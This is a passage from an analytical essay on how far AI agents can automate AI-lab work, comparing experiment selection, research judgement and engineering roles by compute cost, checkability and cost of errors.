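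The same approach takes a lot of computing time with larger models. Hugging Face's standard test took a day and a half on eight processors. Testing 700 changes that way would take about 200,000 processor-hours, more than the team spent on all its tests and debugging for SmolLM3. Someone whose ideas worked one time in five could find 20 improvements with 100 tests, or about 29,000 processor-hours. Good judgement is therefore worth more when each experiment takes more computing time, and frontier labs run some of the most compute-intensive experiments in the field.

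Trying everything also produces false successes. If 5% of useless changes pass a test by luck, 680 of them yield 34 apparent improvements, more than the 20 real ones. Repeating the tests will expose most of the false ones, but that uses more compute.

*AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress that *TastyBench* quotes, similarly concluded that labs would soon run into limits on hardware and waiting time unless they chose experiments better. That hasn't happened yet, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Brute force may keep working until agents have used up the ideas that small tests can settle.

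### Whether judgement is just another skill

AI might remain bad at research judgement and then improve fairly suddenly. Anthropic compares this skill with explaining why a joke is funny, which models also once failed to do. Models have recently overcome a related weakness in learning from practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models failed to get better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models improve substantially over ten games.

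Judgement may not improve automatically as models become more intelligent, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol also did no better than chance on *TASTE*.

Labs can also train judgement directly. A lab could hide the results of thousands of its past experiments and train a model to predict them. A program could score the predictions immediately, which would remove the delay and much of the ambiguity. The records would include failures, so the model would learn some of what researchers never publish. The model might become very good at predicting which change will lower the loss, but it would be less help in deciding whether a lower loss is still the right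 goal, because past experiments don't contain an answer to that.

The case that judgement is replaced last is therefore weak for choosing experiments and much stronger for choosing problems. People who cite *TasteVal* and people who cite the rejected papers can each be right about a different part of a researcher's job, but both positions look stronger than they are when the two skills are treated as one.

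### Research with a score and engineering without one

Some research may be easier to automate than ordinary engineering. Making a training program faster is research by most definitions, and Claude does it better than people. But OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks that involved running models for users. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all their own engineering, but their projects were small and didn't build on years of undocumented decisions.

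Work that depends on an organization's own context remains difficult even for the newest models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their colleagues' regular tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Like engineering in an old system, these tasks require a model to gather context missing from its instructions, though they are neither frontier research nor infrastructure work.

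### Four roles compared

The reasons for expecting judgement to be replaced last apply to any job, so we can also use them to compare roles. The comparison should also include how much harm errors cause, because that affects whether a lab will let an agent work unsupervised. The ratings below are rough estimates for typical work.

| Role | Ease of checking | Unwritten context | Delay of feedback | Cost of an error |
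|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineer | High: tests and a quick look | Low to moderate | Minutes to days | Usually small and reversible |
| Research engineer running others' experiments | Mixed: scores are clear, silent bugs are not | Moderate | Hours to days | A wasted run or a false conclusion |
| Infrastructure engineer | Mixed: rare faults escape tests | High | Minutes for a crash, months for a rare fault | Thousands of idle machines |
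| Research scientist choosing directions | Low: experts disagree | High | Months or longer | Months of staff time and compute |

A lab may keep a person in a job that an agent does nearly as well if mistakes in that job are expensive. Suppose an agent makes one more uncaught mistake per 100 changes than an engineer does. If each mistake on a web page takes an hour to repair, the agent adds an average of 36 seconds of repair time per change. If each mistake on a cluster leaves 10,000 processors idle for an hour at $4 apiece, the agent adds an average cost of $400 per change. The lab could reasonably let the agent change the web page without review and still have an engineer approve everything it does to the cluster.

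Research engineers look more exposed to replacement than their title suggests. An agent can already run most experiments that someone else has designed. The remaining difficulty is mainly silent bugs, which planted errors and repeated runs can help find. A junior software engineer's tasks are at least as easy to hand over, but a junior engineer can move to other work more easily than an engineer who specializes in one kind of experiment. Performance engineers are also exposed, despite their seniority, because a lab can check their results by timing them.

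Infrastructure engineers may keep their work longer than some research scientists. A scientist who spends most of the week improving a score on an established metric is doing what agents do best. An engineer who knows why a cluster fails once every few months has knowledge that a model can't easily get from the code or from practice, and the lab has a strong reason not to let the model learn by breaking the cluster.
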